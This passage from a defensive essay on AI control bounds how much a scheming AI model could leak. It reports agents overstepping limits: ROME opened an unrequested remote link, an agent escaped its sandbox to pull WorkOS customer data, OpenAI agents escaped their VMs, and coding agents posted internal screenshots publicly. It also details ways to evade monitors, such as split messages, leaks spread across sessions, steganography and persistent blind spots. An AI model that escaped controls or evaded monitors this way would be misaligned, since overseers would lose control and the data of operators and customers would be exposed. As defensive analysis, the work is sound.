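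Suppose a detector catches 99 per cent of documents with planted instructions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. A scheming model reads a harmless contract and leaks the price. The detector examines only the contract, so it has a 1 per cent chance of raising an alarm whether or not the model leaks the price. A better detector, which wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of harmless documents, would raise the alarm even less often.

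Lan and colleagues also suggest marking all outside text and tracking its influence, so that the application can block any tool call the marked text has affected. This could stop a human-directed leak even if the outgoing data looked harmless. But if a scheming model has read only trusted files, there is no marked text to track.

A defender could instead mark the secret and track where it goes. Nobody can reliably tell which of the model's later words the secret influenced, so the application would have to treat everything the model wrote after reading it as marked. Blocking all that text would make most assistants useless. The marks could still narrow an investigation, because a session cannot leak a password that never reached it directly or through saved notes.

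The assumption that an attack must get past the input filters matters most, because its failure removes a layer of defence. Suppose a company finds that planted text gets past its input filters 1 per cent of the time, and that when it does, data gets out 10 per cent of the time. An attack then succeeds 0.1 per cent of the time. A scheming model doesn't have to get past the input filters, so its chance per attempt is 10 per cent, a hundred times higher, and improving the filters would not reduce it.

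Agents have already crossed boundaries without any hostile text. *Let It Flow* (2025), a report on training an agent model called ROME, describes a burst of firewall alerts from the training servers. The developers first suspected a network misconfiguration or an outside intruder. They then compared the alert times with their own logs and found that the agent had started the connections itself. In one case, it had opened a remote-access link to an outside address, which was not part of any task. The developers do not report that confidential data left, but such a link could have carried it.

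*A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find a settings file during a routine code review. It instead collected all the variables stored on the computer and leaked live passwords.

Neither case is evidence of scheming. The ROME developers described the agent's behaviour as a side effect of training it to use tools. But in both cases, an input filter could have worked perfectly and found nothing.

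### Approved destinations and recognisable data

A defender who cannot rely on checking what comes in can still check what goes out. An allowlist assumes that approved destinations are safe. In 2025 researchers disclosed ForcedLeak, a human-directed leak in Salesforce's AI agent platform, Agentforce. The data went to an approved domain whose registration had expired. Anyone could have bought the domain for as little as $5, according to The Hacker News (2025).

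Salesforce regained control of the domain name and began enforcing its list of trusted addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*. A year later, another leak, SalesBleed, bypassed that safeguard through domain name lookups. Salesforce fixed SalesBleed in August 2026, according to Poireault (2026) in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*.

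*PixelLeak*, published by the security company Glow in September 2026, describes a leak that checking who owns a site would not have prevented. More than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations were on public pages of GitHub, a site where developers share code. Developers had asked coding agents to show reviewers that a visual change worked. GitHub's tool for attaching images to a private review worked in a browser but not through the text commands the agents used, so the agents put the images in public repositories. Markovic (2026) also reported, in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, that the images included billing records.

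The images were posted on GitHub, a familiar site under its rightful owner's control. An allowlist that names only the site would allow uploads to public repositories as well as a company's private ones. In 93 per cent of the cases, the images were in repositories under employees' own usernames, so a company that checked only its official account would have missed them. A stricter rule that named the permitted accounts and forbade public posting would prevent this leak, but it would not stop a model from hiding a message in text it is supposed to send to an approved recipient.

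The screenshots also got past checks that assume leaked data is recognisable. Glow warns that scanners "read text, not pixels". A company can add software that reads the text in images, but data could still leak in other forms. For free text, no general fix is possible, because steganography has been proven able to be secure.

### The visible answer and split messages

Monitors that check only the answer the user sees miss secrets sent in web requests, as they did in nearly all of the successful attacks by Lan and colleagues. The defender can fix this by recording traffic at every exit, including services that process files after the conversation ends. The defender then assumes that the list of exits is complete, which is more useful than assuming that any leak will appear in the answer.

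Other monitors judge each message alone, which fails if the sender splits a secret across several messages. Lan and colleagues found that splitting made their attacks less reliable. Data leaked in 60 to 90 per cent of runs with split messages and in nearly all runs without them. They suggest that the small model they used lost track of the longer instructions. A more capable model, acting on its own plan, may not have this problem.

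The study's figures for how well splitting avoids detection are inconsistent. It reports that sensitive data appeared in the first request in 26.3 per cent of split runs, but in the first three requests in 15.8 per cent. By the study's own definition, the second figure can't be lower than the first. The experiment still shows that data can leave in pieces, but a defender should not use either percentage in a bound.

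Lan and colleagues recommend comparing requests with one another and limiting the number of requests per session. Both measures help, but a sender can get around a limit that resets with each session by spreading a secret over several sessions. If the limit holds leakage to 64 bits per session, four sessions are enough to leak a 256-bit key. The defender has to add up everything that could reveal a particular secret, across all sessions and recipients, for as long as the secret is in use.

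### Small transfers, timing and the serving software

Relying on alarms based on volume means assuming that only bulk transfers matter. A breach at WorkOS, a company that makes login software, shows that these alarms can miss the start of an intrusion. The intruder was a security researcher's AI agent that had escaped its test environment, according to WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026), the agent first gained access to an internal sales tool on 25 October, but WorkOS didn't notice until 30 October, when the agent retrieved records in bulk and the number of queries rose sharply.

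This agent came from outside the company, so the case is weak evidence about a model leaking its own operator's data. But the volume alarm would have had the same weakness against such a model. It responded to the bulk transfer, after the earlier access had gone unnoticed for five days.

Small secrets often leak without any bulk transfer. The OECD's *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026), an AI incident database entry, cites figures from the security company GitGuardian. In 2025, code changes written with AI help exposed secrets at twice the rate of those by human developers. GitGuardian counted nearly 29 million exposed secrets that year, though AI was not responsible for all of them.

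As with volume limits, the assumption is reasonable for model weights but fails for a password. A more sensitive alarm would not help much, so the defender has to keep the password away from the model or replace it before an outsider can collect enough of it.

Content checks also tend to ignore the timing and size of messages. To fix this, a system can send messages at a constant pace and add dummy messages, as Metere describes, and also pad messages to a fixed length. Dummy messages can hide from a network observer whether the agent had anything to send, but perhaps not from the recipient, who reads the messages and can tell which are real.

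All these checks depend on the software that runs them. Metere assumes the attacker has not compromised the system the monitor runs on. That may be reasonable for a model with few privileges, but OpenAI's agents got past the controls on their test machines. OpenAI later resumed training without live internet access, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Agents Demonstrate VM Escapes and Secret Cross-Sandbox Communication* (2026). If the model can't reach the logs or the checking server, replay verification reduces the amount of software the defender has to trust and makes it easier to inspect.

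### Which assumptions a repair can restore

| Assumption | Evidence against it | With a model adversary | Can a repair restore it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leak begins with hostile input that a detector can find | ROME opened an outside connection unprompted | Fails | No |
| Approved destinations are safe | ForcedLeak, EchoLeak and the GitHub screenshots | Partly holds | Yes, if the site cannot forward or publish data and its owner is trusted |
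| Leaked data is recognisable | The screenshots, and proofs that hidden messages can be secure | Fails | Only for forms the inspector knows |
| The visible answer shows everything that left | Web requests in the tests by Lan and colleagues | Fails | Yes, by recording every exit |
| Each message can be judged alone | Secrets split across requests in the same tests | Fails | Yes, by adding up all messages over the secret's lifetime |
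| Only bulk transfers matter | Passwords exposed in ordinary code changes | Partly holds: true for weights, false for keys | Not for small secrets |
| Timing and size carry nothing | Timing tests by Metere | Fails | Mostly, with a fixed pace and fixed sizes |
| The serving software is honest | OpenAI's agents got past their controls | Partly holds | Partly, through isolation and replay |

None of the eight monitoring assumptions holds unconditionally. The repairs that work best enforce a limit on everything that passes through an exit, regardless of the sender's intent. Repairs that depend on recognising a bad input or message have to anticipate what the sender will do.

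*Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a similar problem in training agents. The agents found test answers they were not supposed to have, and when the developers blocked one route to the answers, the agents used another. The developers' advice was to "close the property, not the symptom", for example by generating fresh test cases so that stored answers would be useless. In that study, information leaked in to the agents, but the advice also applies to data going out. Blocking image requests to one forwarding service fixes only a symptom, whereas a defender needs to ensure that no outsider receives more than the permitted number of bits.

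### What monitoring can still do

A monitor can be useful without supporting a bound on how much a model could leak. The firewall that exposed ROME flagged forbidden connections, and because they recurred over several training runs, the developers could trace them to the agent. The firewall did not detect what the agent intended or measure how much data it could send. A monitor can also force a sender to leak more slowly, as the replay monitor did with an attacker who wanted to stay unnoticed.

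Monitoring may deter a scheming model. A model that hopes to gain influence later could lose that chance if someone catches it stealing a password, so even a modest risk of detection might stop it. But this depends on the model's goals and on what it believes about the monitor. The defender knows neither, so although deterrence is a reason to run a monitor, it can't be used to set an upper bound on how much the model could leak.

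Repeated attempts appear to favour the defender. If a monitor catches each attempt with probability d, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it catches at least one of n attempts is

1 − (1 − d)ⁿ

If d is 5 per cent, the monitor will probably miss a single attempt, but it has a 99.4 per cent chance of catching at least one of a hundred attempts.

The result changes if the same blind spot affects every attempt. Suppose the sender picks one hiding method at random and keeps using it. In the third column of the table below, the monitor cannot detect half of the methods and has a 10 per cent chance of catching each use of the others. In the last column, it cannot detect 95 per cent of the methods and always catches the rest. The average chance of catching a single attempt is 5 per cent in every case.

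| Attempts | Independent attempts | Monitor blind to half the methods | Monitor blind to 95% of the methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 32.6% | 5% |
| 50 | 92.3% | 49.7% | 5% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 50.0% | 5% |

The first row is the same for all three monitors, so a defender who tries many methods once each cannot tell the monitors apart. Repeating each method would reveal the difference, but the results would cover only the tested methods, and a scheming model may use another.

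The GitHub screenshots show how a monitor's blind spot can persist. At one software company, more than a dozen agents saved the public-posting method as a reusable skill within a week, and together they uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings. These uploads were not independent chances of detection for a monitor that could not read images, because the same blind spot applied to each one. Related attempts can also help a defender whose monitor adds up weak evidence from many messages, but only if each message leaves some evidence that the monitor can detect.

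The formula also leaves out how much the sender has leaked by the time the monitor catches it. If attempts are independent and d is 5 per cent, an average of 19 messages get through before the first detection. If each message can carry a whole 256-bit key, the first one leaks the key 95 per cent of the time, even though the monitor is almost certain to catch the sender eventually. To reduce the chance of losing the key in one message to one in a million, the monitor would have to catch 99.9999 per cent of attempts and block them before delivery.

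Late detection can still limit the harm from some leaks. A company can replace a stolen key if it discovers the theft before anyone uses the key, but it can't undo the leak of a confidential document that an outsider has already read.

### What to record with a bound

Anyone who claims a bound should record which leak routes it covers, which assumptions it relies on, how the defender tests each assumption, and what event would void the claim. Two systems for training agents show how to do parts of this.

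In *Signed RL Environments* (2026), the agent runs in a container (an isolated software environment) with no network route out. Its web requests go to a program called the door, which forwards nothing. The door gives the agent any files the task supplies, answers some requests as if they had gone out, and refuses the rest. After each tool call, the system stops every program the agent started, so none can keep running unobserved. Software outside the agent's control signs the records, which makes later changes detectable.

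The exits are easy to count because there is only one gateway, and it forwards nothing. This setup works for training tasks with a simulated cloud service. An office assistant that has to read live websites needs a gateway that forwards some requests, so the defender must limit what information those requests can carry.

In *Arctic-SWE* (2026), each sandbox tests its network boundary at startup by trying to contact three addresses that the network rules should block. If any of them responds, the run stops. The developers also warn against relying on settings that tell programs to use an approved route, because the model can see and remove those settings, so the network has to enforce the route.

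Passing this test shows only that the three addresses were unreachable when the sandbox started. It does not rule out a route nobody has thought of. The test is good at catching misconfiguration, though. A similar attempt to reach an ordinary website could have revealed that Anthropic's supposedly offline tests were connected to the internet.

For the office manager's assistant, the security officer claimed a limit of 1,000 bits a day through web requests and answers. The record beside that figure might look like this:

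| The bound relies on | Test | Event that voids the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Web requests and answers are the only exits, and the meter counts both | Try to send a harmless marker by every known route, including name lookups and generated files | A marker gets out uncounted, or the company adds a tool or connects another service |
| The limit covers timing and length as well as words | Compare sending times and message sizes with the permitted values | A message leaves at another time or in another size |
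| The daily total covers all sessions and recipients | Send small markers from several sessions at once and check the total | A restart resets the count, or one session goes uncounted |
| The model cannot change the meter or its log | Try to alter both using the model's permissions, and check the log's signatures | A signature fails, or the model gains administrator access |

The officer should add new routes to the tests as they appear in published leaks or in the assistant's own behaviour. The *Avalon-M1* developers first found many of their leaks by watching what agents did, not by reviewing the code.

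The record also needs the date and result of every test. If a test fails, the officer cannot rely on the bound for any time since that test last passed, and should replace every key the assistant could have read in that period. With monthly tests, the period could be as long as a month. Testing at the start and end of every session would usually shorten it to one session.
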